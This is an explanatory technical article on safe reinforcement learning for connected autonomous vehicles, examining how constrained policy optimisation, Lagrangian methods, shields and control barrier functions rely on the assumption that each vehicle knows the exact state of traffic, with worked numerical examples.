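# Safe reinforcement learning for connected autonomous vehicles and the assumption of an accurate state

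## What a connected autonomous vehicle knows and how it learns to drive

A connected autonomous vehicle (CAV) is a self-driving vehicle that exchanges data by radio with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. Radio messages between vehicles are called V2V (vehicle-to-vehicle), and V2X (vehicle-to-everything) covers messages between a vehicle and anything else, including other vehicles. With this data, a car can get information about traffic that its own cameras and radar cannot detect, and several cars can coordinate, for instance when they merge.

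Many researchers train the driving software by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Because a driving program's errors include crashes, safe reinforcement learning adds a safety requirement. Some methods limit the expected penalty for accidents and other violations during training. Others check each action before the vehicle carries it out. Most assume that every vehicle has the exact current positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. On a road, sensors and radios provide less accurate data, and a safety proof that assumes exact positions may not hold for approximate ones.

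### Learning from reward

A car on a ramp might have to join a motorway while another car approaches in the nearest lane. Ten times a second, a computer in the first car takes in the situation and outputs a command, called the action, such as accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The state is the true positions, speeds and headings of both cars. After each action, the car receives a reward, a number from a formula the designer wrote, with a small positive amount for progress along the road and a large negative amount for a collision. The policy is the learned rule that turns the information available to the car into an action. It is usually a neural network, trained by adjusting its parameters.

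The reward of a single moment is a poor guide. Accelerating into a closing gap earns progress for two seconds and then a crash. Training therefore aims at the discounted return, the sum of all the rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, set γ to 0.99 for vehicles that act every 0.1 seconds. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 points. With this γ, a collision one second ahead lowers the return by about 90 points, and one ten seconds ahead lowers it by about 37. A policy that brakes on the ramp and gives up a few points of progress therefore earns a higher return than one that collides.

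During training the policy tries actions, partly at random, and an update makes those actions more probable that led to a better return than expected. The expectation comes from a second network, the critic, which estimates the return from a given situation. All this takes a great deal of driving. Xu and colleagues trained each policy on what amounts to 57 hours of simulated traffic, with 12 or 16 vehicles on the road at once. Penalties alone did not make the result safe. Ten policies that had learned from a common reward, one that penalises a vehicle for coming within a few moments of a collision, still had 0.86 collisions per kilometre on the road layout they had trained on, and 1.27 on a new one. (The count includes contact with lane boundaries.)

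The theory behind this procedure treats driving as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the policy takes the current state as input. If that input is incomplete or corrupted, the problem becomes partially observable and much harder to solve, and guarantees for the simpler problem do not automatically carry over.

### Several vehicles that learn together

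The other cars on the motorway may be learning too. Palanisamy (2019), in *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this breaks a basic condition of the single-vehicle theory. A car that learns alone treats the others as part of its surroundings, so its surroundings change if the others change their behaviour as they learn. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) deals with this by training the vehicles together. The designer decides how closely their goals align, for example by adding a weighted share of the other cars' progress and safety to each car's reward.

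Connected autonomous vehicles are usually trained together but act separately, an arrangement called centralised training with decentralised execution. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version. Each vehicle's policy takes only that vehicle's own information as input. Its critic, which is used to improve the policy, receives the information and actions of all the vehicles, so it can separate the effect of this car's braking from the effect of its neighbour's acceleration. The critic is not needed after training, when each car drives on its own policy. Xu and colleagues follow the same pattern, with one policy network that all vehicles share.

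Separate execution means that a car on the road never receives the overview that shaped its policy. It acts on what it has.

### What reaches the car

A CAV gets information from its own instruments, from sensors pointed at its surroundings, and by radio. *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical set of information. The car has its own location, speed, acceleration and lane, and nearby connected vehicles send it the same information about themselves. It also has the location and speed of unconnected vehicles, such as human-driven cars, either from its own sensors or from other cars and roadside equipment that detected them.

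The standard V2V message in the United States is the Basic Safety Message. Vehicles broadcast it about ten times a second, and its core part gives the sender's size, position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering-wheel angle, according to the US Department of Transportation report *Vehicle information exchange needs for mobility applications*. The format is part of SAE's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024), an industry standard that dates from 2006. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed requiring V2V equipment on new cars. It put the range at 300 metres or more, nearly double that of some sensors then in use, and stressed that radio works around corners and through other vehicles. In India, a draft rule of August 2026 would require V2V on new vehicles, including two-wheelers, from October 2028,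 according to *Auto firms comfortable with V2V rollout after longer implementation window* (Patel, 2026).

CAVs can also broadcast lists of the objects they have detected, which is called cooperative perception. A car behind a lorry can then learn of the vehicle in front of the lorry, even if that vehicle has no radio. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, simulated this on a four-lane motorway where half the vehicles were CAVs. With perfect onboard sensors and no radio, a car located only about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres, because other vehicles blocked the view. With perfect messages as well, the share rose to about 98% and stayed there at longer distances. An estimate counted if it fell within 5 metres of the real vehicle, which is a loose standard because a typical car is shorter than that.

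### State, observation and the exact-state assumption

The last few paragraphs describe the car's observation, which it puts together from sensors and messages. The state is the vehicles' actual positions and motion. Palanisamy describes the observation as a degraded function of the state, and the difference between the two is the state error. If a neighbour is at position ℓ with speed v, the car works with ℓ + e₁ and v + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in position and speed.

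The exact-state assumption is that these errors are always zero, so the observation matches the true state without delay. An incomplete observation does not by itself violate the assumption. In Shi and colleagues' work, each car observes only itself and a few neighbours, which does no harm as long as the observed values are correct and the omitted cars do not affect the decision.

Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most safe reinforcement learning methods assume accurate state information, and the assumption is still in use. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues assumed that all vehicles are cooperative CAVs that can share their states and routes over reliable, delay-free radio, and they claim their guarantee only under their stated assumptions. Simulators make accurate state information easy to assume. *CARLA* (2017) introduced one of the best known, an open-source simulator with towns,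 vehicles, sensors and weather. CARLA's *Python API reference* documents a single command that returns any simulated vehicle's location, so a researcher can give the policy the true state and skip perception.

On the road the assumption can fail in several ways:

- Noise scatters readings around the true value. A tracking filter, which combines successive readings with a prediction of the motion, smooths much of it out.
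- Bias shifts every reading the same way. If a badly aligned radar places each car half a metre too far left, more readings do not help.
- Delay makes a correct reading out of date. A car at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in the tenth of a second between two safety messages.
- Messages go missing when transmissions collide or the signal fades, and the receiver has to make do with the last one or with its own sensors.
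- Some objects appear in nobody's data. Even with perfect sensors and radio, about 2% of the vehicles in Mohammadisarab and colleagues' simulation escaped every CAV.
- A message can be false, because an attacker forged it or because the sender's own equipment is faulty. NHTSA's proposal included authentication of incoming messages. Authentication can establish that an approved device sent the message, but a position inside it may still be wrong.

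These faults combine when the car merges data from its sources. The software has to decide which reports describe the same vehicle, and when positions are noisy it can merge two real cars into one or split one car into two. Mohammadisarab and colleagues call the extra cars ghost vehicles. When they gave the simulated sensors a large position error, the share of vehicles that a car located with the help of radio fell from 98% to about 75%. Lost messages mattered less, because on average more than three CAVs detected the same vehicle and one report was enough.

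A wrong position can endanger more than the car that receives it. Shi and colleagues describe a merge in which vehicle 1 suddenly misreads the position of vehicle 2. With correct data, all the cars would have kept their speed. Instead, vehicle 1 slows down to yield, a situation vehicle 3 never met in training, so vehicle 3's response is hard to predict. In a CARLA simulation by Zhang and colleagues, two human-driven cars run a red light, and a CAV under a comparison controller hits one of them because it was misled by a falsified location for that car. These cases illustrate how position errors can create danger, but not how often ordinary errors lead to a crash.

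Even researchers who drop the exact-state assumption tend to keep part of it. Shi et al. and Zhang et al. both let a car misjudge its neighbours but assume it knows its own state exactly. A real car also has to estimate its own position, and an error in that estimate changes what it broadcasts to everyone else.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers in this field use different criteria for calling a policy safe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several notions of safety, from limits on average cost to limits on the probability of a violation, and concludes that no single algorithm works for all of them. For CAVs, two of these notions and one practical measure matter most.

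One meaning of "safe" is that a policy's expected cost stays within a budget. The designer assigns a cost to unwanted events, and training keeps the policy's average total cost within that budget. If each collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in 100 meets the requirement. The chance of at least one crash in any 100 trips is then about 63%, and a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day can expect 100 crashes a day. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such a constraint does not bound the cost of every run, and that experimenters can only estimate the average from a finite number of runs.

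A stricter meaning of safety is that the vehicles never leave a set of safe states. Xu and colleagues define this set by distance. At every time step, each vehicle must be at least 10 centimetres from every other vehicle and 2 centimetres from the edges of its lane. This definition does not average over trips, so a policy that crashes once in 100 trips fails, as does one under which two cars once pass 8 centimetres apart without touching. Shields and barrier functions, the modules that check each action, aim for this kind of safety.

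The two meanings coincide when the budget is zero, because if costs are never negative and their average is zero, violations have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive budget is the wrong target where violations are unacceptable, and proposes a training method that aims for zero cost. This is difficult in practice. According to the paper, existing methods in such settings either keep violating the constraint or become safe but perform the task very poorly.

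The practical measure of safety is how few collisions a policy has in tests, usually per kilometre or per run. This measure needs no theory, but it can disagree with the stricter meaning of safety. Xu and colleagues tested a rival safety filter that completed 60 simulated runs without a collision. In 14 of those runs, however, the vehicles at some point reached a state from which the planned emergency manoeuvre would no longer have kept the required clearance, so the filter's guarantee no longer held.

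The strength of a collision count as evidence also depends on the distance driven. In a simulation based on recorded roundabout traffic, Xu and colleagues' own method had no collisions over 115 kilometres. A policy that crashed on average once every 38 kilometres would produce the same result about one time in twenty, so the count alone is only modest evidence of safety. Xu and colleagues also prove that the vehicles stay in the safe set if every car receives the others' exact states without delay.

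## Proofs for constrained policy optimisation when the state is exact

To train a policy under a cost budget, researchers keep a second running total beside the reward: at every step the car receives a cost c as well as a reward r. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of finding the policy π that does the following:

maximise J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ κ

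E is the average over all trips the policy could produce, weighted by their probability, and κ is the cost budget. A problem can have several costs, for example one for collisions and one for speeding, each with its own budget.

### What an optimal policy does with its budget

The theory is older than deep learning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) recounts Eitan Altman's 1999 work on problems with finitely many states and actions. In such problems the best policy depends only on the current state, and linear programming, a standard technique, can find it. Traffic has too many states for this. Two cars with 100 possible positions and 30 possible speeds each already make nine million states, and every further car multiplies the number by 3,000, so researchers use neural networks and approximate methods.

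Altman's result matters for safety because it shows that the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a car can merge in only two styles. The bold style earns 50 points per trip and collides on one trip in ten, for an average cost of 0.1. The cautious style earns 45 points and collides on one trip in 200, for an average cost of 0.005. With a budget of 0.01, the bold style is not allowed on its own, and the cautious style leaves half the budget unused. The best policy is to drive boldly on a random one in 19 trips and cautiously on the rest, which brings the average cost to exactly 0.01 and raises the average reward to about 45.3. The CMDP counts this mixture as safe, although passengers on a bold trip face a one-in-ten risk of a crash.

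Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, prove a general version of this. Whenever some policy that exceeds the budget would earn more reward than the best permitted policy, the best permitted policy uses its whole budget (for a slightly enlarged class of policies), so it has no margin for errors in its observations.

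### A price on cost

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by charging for cost. The price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, enters a combined objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − κ)

Training then repeats three steps. It improves the policy as usual but with r − λc as the reward, estimates the new policy's average cost J_C(π), and updates the multiplier by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − κ)), where α is the step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit κ and falls, though never below zero, while it is under κ.

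In the merging example, the bold and cautious styles score equally when the Lagrange multiplier is about 52.6. Training picks the bold style below that value and the cautious style above it, so it alternates between them near 52.6. Each bold round exceeds the budget by 0.09 and each cautious round falls 0.005 below it, so 18 cautious rounds reverse the multiplier's rise from one bold round. The average cost over these rounds is exactly the budget of 0.01, but training could stop on a bold round, whose policy has a cost ten times the budget.

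The method is based on a duality theorem, which states that with the right penalty weight, the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same best value. Kushwaha and colleagues state it for problems with finitely many states and actions, or with a convex set of policies, meaning that a blend of any two policies in the set is also in the set. The policies that one neural network can represent generally do not form a convex set, so for a driving network the theorem is more a motivation for the method than a proof.

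A designer could also fix the penalty weight in advance, but a good value is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a circle and penalised for leaving a safe strip. With a weight of 1 the robot accumulated very large penalties, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

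An adjustable Lagrange multiplier did better in their tests and usually brought the robots within their cost limits in the end, but costs could jump during training. The four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and the multiplier was too low for its new ability. Starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler simulated robot within its limit but could cut its reward substantially. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) also points out that the Lagrangian method gives no guarantee for the policies produced before training converges.

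Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the oscillations and frequent safety violations that persist in existing Lagrangian methods to sensitivity to parameter settings and a lag in the Lagrange multiplier. Their method adjusts the multiplier using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering, and reduced the number of violations by up to 74%.

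### CPO and the limit on each update

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to satisfy the safety constraint at least approximately, since a robot or a car can do damage while it learns. Their algorithm, CPO, recalculates the constraint's Lagrange multiplier from scratch at each update and limits how far the update can move the policy.

An update starts with driving. The current policy π_k produces a batch of trips, 50,000 or 100,000 steps in their experiments. From this batch CPO has to predict what a changed policy π would cost, without driving π. It does so with the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra future cost the car can expect if it takes action a in state s and afterwards goes back to π_k, compared with following π_k throughout. The estimate is

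J_C(π) ≈ J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

where the states s come from the trips of the old policy and the actions a from the new one. This is an approximation because the new policy would visit other states. A car that accelerates harder on the ramp reaches the motorway earlier and meets gaps that the old trips never included.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so CPO limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. Its average over the visited states may be at most δ. The policies in the 2017 experiments draw each command from a bell curve. If the spread of the curve stays the same, δ = 0.01 allows the centre to move by about 0.14 standard deviations per update, or 0.14 metres per second squared for a car whose acceleration commands have a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared.

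Because the limit applies to an average, it is looser in rare situations, such as near-collisions. A situation that makes up 1% of the driving could use up the whole allowance, and the centre could then move by 1.4 standard deviations there.

CPO selects the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that satisfy the KL limit and have an estimated cost of at most κ. For a neural network policy, it solves this problem using linear approximations of reward and cost, then shortens the step until the batch estimates satisfy both limits.

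After a bad update, there may be no policy within the KL limit that meets the cost budget. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and moves the policy as far as the KL limit allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest. For example, if the average cost is 0.05, the budget is 0.01 and one update can remove at most 0.015, two recovery steps can bring the cost to 0.02, and an ordinary update can then reach the budget. The policy is over budget throughout the recovery. A successor, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), first improves the reward and then projects the policy to the nearest one that meets the constraint, so each update still has a solution.

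Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin. They trained a small network to predict the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps (20 for the larger robots) and added that chance to the cost. In their tests, the margin made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error.

### How much the bound allows

For the policy after one update, Achiam and colleagues prove

J_C(π_new) ≤ κ + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

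Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. If a collision costs 1, ε = 0.1 means that in the worst state the new policy's choice of action changes the expected number of future collisions by 0.1.

The excess in the formula arises because the new policy would visit different states from the old one. The total shift in how often the car is in each state is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference between the policies' action probabilities. By a standard inequality, the KL limit keeps that average difference to at most √(δ/2). Each unit of shift can add at most ε of error to the cost estimate, and summing over future steps gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying these terms gives the excess.

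With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.014. Dividing by 0.01² = 0.0001 gives an excess of about 140. But if the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so even the worst possible policy satisfies the bound. If a collision ends the trip, the total cannot exceed 1. At γ = 0.995, the value in the 2017 experiments, the excess grows to about 563, while the maximum total is only 200.

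Smaller steps could make the bound informative, but reducing the excess from 140 to 1 requires a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and each update could then move the centre of the bell curve by only a thousandth of a standard deviation. Achiam and colleagues describe an update with a strict guarantee, note that its steps might be too small in practice, and offer CPO as the practical approximation. The bound also applies to an exact solution of the update problem, whereas the program solves a simplified problem using estimates from samples.

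The case for CPO is therefore mostly experimental. On five combinations of task and simulated robot, with 5 or 10 repetitions each, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while the method with an adjustable penalty often over- or undercorrected. This is good evidence that small policy updates behave well on those tasks, but it does not provide a number that a safety engineer could use for a car.

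### An average over trips

Even a tight bound would limit only J_C, and a low average can include some very bad trips. In one of the 2017 tasks, a robot that had to avoid bombs had a budget of 0.1, or roughly one bomb in ten runs. The average also depends on the starting situations in training, so a policy that stays within budget in simulated daytime traffic is not guaranteed to do so on a motorway at rush hour.

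Discounting weakens the guarantee further, because late costs count for little. With γ = 0.99, a policy that acts ten times a second and crashes on every trip after 46 seconds has a discounted cost of 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or 0.0098, so it meets a budget of 0.01. A designer can use a separate discount factor for cost and set it closer to 1, but this shrinks the denominator (1 − γ)² in CPO's bound and makes the bound even looser.

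Tangri and Calliess (2026) observe that the field has mainly constrained expected cost. Their *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* instead limits the probability that a trip's total cost reaches a threshold. Since that probability is hard to optimise directly, they bound it with a classical inequality that needs only the mean and variance of the cost. If the threshold is 100, the permitted probability 5% and the mean cost 50, the standard deviation has to stay below about 11.5. If the costs were known to be normally distributed, a standard deviation of up to about 30 would be allowed. The stricter limit lets the policy learn without first failing, and Tangri and Calliess report no constraint violations during training in environments where the constraint was achievable. Their worst-case bound contains the same factor √(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)² as CPO's, so it has the same problem with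 long horizons.

These proofs do not guarantee safety at each moment of a trip. Kushwaha and colleagues note that researchers usually use shields and barrier functions for rules such as "never closer than two metres".

### Where the true state enters

All the results so far take the true state s for granted, and they do so at several points:

- The policy is a function π(a | s). Two identical true situations always lead to the same action probabilities.
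- The cost is a function of the true state too. In simulation the program knows whether two cars touched or came within two metres of each other. A real car would notice a collision, but it would have to calculate a near miss from its own position estimates. If those estimates put the neighbour too far away, the near miss costs nothing.
- The cost advantage A_C(s, a), from which CPO predicts the effect of an update, comes from a critic network that takes s as its input. Lagrangian methods with a cost critic need the state in the same way.
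- The batch of trips consists of true states, and CPO averages both the estimated cost and the KL limit over them. The ε in the bound is a maximum over all true states, including those that no trip has visited.
- The proof treats driving as a Markov decision process. Observations with errors generally do not form one, because earlier observations may help to predict the next.

Researchers can remove some assumptions of an exact state and keep others. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives the policy only observations but still defines the set of unsafe states on the true state.

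### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Constrained training in 2026 still relies largely on the two ideas above. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among methods that learn without a model of their surroundings. They combine the adjustable penalty with a standard learning algorithm, as in PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian. SAC-Lagrangian needs less driving data than CPO because it reuses data from old trips, but it has no formal safety guarantee. Nearly all the public software libraries listed in the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, updated in April 2026, include CPO and the Lagrangian variants. The newest method of this type, *SGPC* (November 2026), adds a further constraint to the policy update of these data-reusing algorithms. Its policy and both its critics take the state s as input.

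For several vehicles that learn together, Kushwaha and colleagues describe MACPO, a 2023 extension of CPO. The vehicles update their policies one after another, and each has its own KL limit, chosen so that no other vehicle's cost goes over budget. In theory, the team's reward never falls and every constraint holds after every round, which is a stronger guarantee than CPO's. It depends on very small steps, because the proof adds a penalty for each vehicle that changes its policy. With γ = 0.99, a largest cost advantage of 0.1 and a KL limit of 0.01, the penalty is about 40 per vehicle. For twelve vehicles the total is about 475, again on a scale where the maximum is 100. The proof also relies on a joint state that includes all the vehicles, so an error in any car's position affects it.

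Kushwaha and colleagues judge that the problem of learning safely from incomplete information "remains largely open". There has been one clear theoretical advance since then. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, October 2026) drops the assumption that the policy receives the true state, and bounds both the lost reward and the excess cost after a finite amount of training. It is the first paper to do this for an agent that learns by interacting with an unknown environment.

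A Lagrangian method trains the policy, which uses a window of the most recent observations and actions in place of the state. The proof assumes that each new observation shrinks the effect of earlier beliefs by at least a fixed fraction, so the error from forgetting everything before the window falls geometrically with the window's length. Training can subtract this error from the budget so that any policy within the reduced budget also meets the real one.

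The method keeps a table with an entry for every possible window, and the result can require a table too large to store. If each observation removes 10% of the influence of earlier history and γ is 0.99, the window has to cover 94 steps before the error in total cost falls below 1. With five kinds of observation and four actions, there are about 10¹²³ such windows. Zaccaria and colleagues tested the method with much shorter windows on a grid of 49 squares, where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares. They list continuous problems, such as driving, as future work.

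The guarantee also covers only the average of all the policies during training, so the policy can still alternate between bold and cautious driving, as in the merging example, and the final policy may be over budget. The guarantee still relies on weaker forms of the exact-state assumption. The agent receives a cost calculated from the true state, and its sensors must make random errors with fixed probabilities, which rules out an attacker who chooses the errors.

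## Proofs for shields and barrier functions when the state is exact

Shields and barrier functions check every action instead of limiting an average, so proofs about them cover each moment of a trip, both during and after training. Unlike CPO and the Lagrangian methods, they need a model of how the car and the traffic around it can move.

### Masking, replacement and projection

The check is a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if the designer's method has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. It may reject an action that is in fact safe, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 47 works that use such a check and sorted them by how they correct the policy:

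- Masking removes the unverified actions before the policy chooses.
- Replacement swaps an unverified choice for a verified action, either a random one or a fixed fallback such as braking.
- Projection swaps it for the verified action closest to the policy's choice.

Suppose the car on the ramp accelerates with probability 60%, holds its speed with 30% and brakes with 10%, and accelerating is the only unsafe action. The corrected car behaves quite differently under each method:

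| Correction | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 75% | 25% |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement by braking | 30% | 70% |
| Projection to the closest safe action | 90% | 10% |

Masking preserves the policy's preferences among the safe actions, but it requires finding every safe action at each step, whereas replacement requires finding only one. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is natural for accelerations but may not exist for separate manoeuvres. Projection also moves every rejected action to the edge of the safe set, so a learning policy explores that edge much more than the interior.

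In experiments with a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that all the methods prevented violations and that replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Penalising each intervention improved training further. Neither task involves traffic, so the ranking may not carry over to driving. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the usual replacements for ignoring how the substitute action affects later performance. Their shield simulates several steps ahead before picking a substitute, and they tested it on grid worlds.

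The safety guarantee is the same for every kind of correction. φ(s, a) equals 1 only if every state that can follow is safe and has at least one verified action. By induction, a car that starts in a safe state with a verified action, and takes only verified actions, stays safe at every later step. Computing φ is hard because a state can look safe when a crash is already unavoidable. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked but lethal at high speed.

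### A shield computed from a formal model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before the car drives, in four steps:

1. The designer writes the safety rule as an automaton, a simple machine whose states record what the rule has to remember. A rule that the indicator must be on for three seconds before a lane change needs a state for each second. One error state stands for a broken rule.
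2. The designer writes a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes coarsely how the surroundings can react to each action. It must include everything that can really happen, and it may include more.
3. A program combines the two automata into a game between two players, the car and its environment. The environment may make any move that the abstraction allows. The car loses if the rule's automaton reaches the error state.
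4. The program computes the winning region, the set of game states from which the car can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does.

A toy version of car following on a road divided into cells shows how the last step works. At each step, the rear car changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 cells per step and then moves, while the front car stays still or moves forward one cell. The gap must never shrink to zero.

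Among the states where the rear car has speed 4, the program first removes those with gaps of 3 cells or fewer, because the car still moves 3 cells after braking. Then it removes every state in which each action can lead to a state it has already removed. This removes gaps of 4 and 5, since braking from there leaves a gap of 1 or 2 at speed 3, which is too short. Another round removes a gap of 6. From a gap of 7, the car can brake to speeds 3, 2, 1 and 0 and stop with one cell left, so the winning region at speed 4 starts at a gap of 7.

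The shield permits an action only if every possible response of the environment keeps the game in the winning region. At a gap of 10 cells and speed 4, it permits only braking, because holding speed could reduce the gap to 6. At 11 cells, it also permits holding speed. The front car may well keep moving, but the shield does not rely on that.

Every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the game inside the region however the environment responds, and the shield permits only such actions. The policy therefore cannot leave the region, and the shield always has at least one action to offer. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far.

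The construction counts the game as won if the environment does anything the abstraction excludes, so the guarantee ends. In the toy example, this happens if the front car reverses, because the designer left reversing out of the abstraction.

The main practical limit is the number of states. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the method works only for small sets of discrete states. Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a water tank with one valve, already leads to a game with 602 states. Rules about motion make the game larger. Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, a shield must store the last two positions to enforce a limit on acceleration, and the last three to enforce a limit on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). With 1,000 possible positions, that means up to a million pairs or a billion triples.

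### Shields that allow some risk

The shield described so far blocks every action that might lead to a violation, however small the probability. On a road where another driver could always swerve, this may rule out most driving. Researchers have therefore built shields that aim to keep the probability of a crash below a limit, such as one crash per million trips. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines what such shields can guarantee.

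A common design, the δ-shield, blocks an action if its risk is too much higher than that of the safest action in the same state. Heck and colleagues show that this does not guarantee a limit on the risk of the whole trip, because many small risks, each acceptable by itself, can add up.

They also prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. In their example, the limit is 50% and a fork sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each branch, one action is certain to end in a crash and another is safe. A policy that crashes on only one branch meets the limit exactly, but a policy that crashes on both exceeds it. When the agent is about to crash on the left branch, the shield cannot tell whether the policy would also have crashed on the right,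 because it observes only the branch the agent took.

A designer therefore has to give up either safety or some of the safe policies. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield uses the worst case for branches it does not observe. It is safe, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no risk. Their optimistic shield uses the best case and allows every policy that meets the limit, along with some that exceed it. Between the two are saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist and give a method that approaches one by adding permitted choices from a log of past trips.

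The guarantee of a safe probabilistic shield, like that of a cost budget for collisions, limits the share of trips that end badly, but it holds for any policy behind the shield. Calculating it requires the true probability of every transition, whereas the abstraction of Alshiekh and colleagues only lists which transitions are possible.

### The barrier condition

Cars move continuously, and a coarse grid wastes road space. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, describe the safe states by a formula instead. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere. For a car that follows another, a simple choice is

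h = gap − 1.5·v − 5

with the gap in metres and v the speed of the following car in metres per second. As long as h ≥ 0, the gap is at least 5 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds.

The controller then limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The decay rate γ sets how quickly the car may use up its safety margin h. Far from the edge of the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly, but at the edge, where h = 0, it cannot fall at all. Earlier methods did not let h fall anywhere, and Ames and colleagues relaxed this condition because it ruled out many harmless movements inside the safe set.

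Suppose the car drives at 15 m/s, the car ahead at 12 m/s, and the gap is 28.5 metres. Then h = 28.5 − 22.5 − 5 = 1. The gap shrinks by 3 metres per second, and an acceleration a changes h by −1.5a per second, so

dh/dt = 12 − 15 − 1.5a

With γ = 1 per second, the condition is −3 − 1.5a ≥ −1, so a can be at most −1.33 m/s². The car must brake at least that hard even though it is still inside the safe set.

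The filter changes the policy's command as little as possible. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (a − a_policy)² subject to a ≤ −1.33

This is a quadratic program, which a computer solves quickly even with several constraints, such as those for other cars and the lane edges. With the single constraint here, the solution is the lower of the policy's acceleration and the barrier's limit, as in the cruise controller in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (Molnar, Orosz and Ames, 2023). A barrier filter thus projects the policy's action onto the set of allowed actions. Here it changes +1 m/s² to −1.33 m/s² and leaves −2 m/s² unchanged.

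The decay rate γ determines how early the car brakes. In the same situation, γ = 0.5 would require braking at 1.67 m/s², while γ = 2 would require only 0.67 m/s² and leave more of the braking for later.

Forward invariance means that a car that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The proof compares h with a curve that falls exactly as fast as the condition permits. If dh/dt ≥ −γh at all times, then h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), which is never negative if h(0) ≥ 0. In the example, h is at least 0.05 after three seconds. If the car ahead keeps its speed and the following car brakes only as hard as the condition requires, the following car is by then driving at about 12.6 m/s with a gap of about 23.9 metres, and it settles at 12 m/s and 23 metres.

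The condition also helps a car that starts outside the safe set. If another car cuts in and leaves a gap of 26.5 metres at the same speeds, h is −1 and the filter requires braking at 2.67 m/s², which brings h back towards zero.

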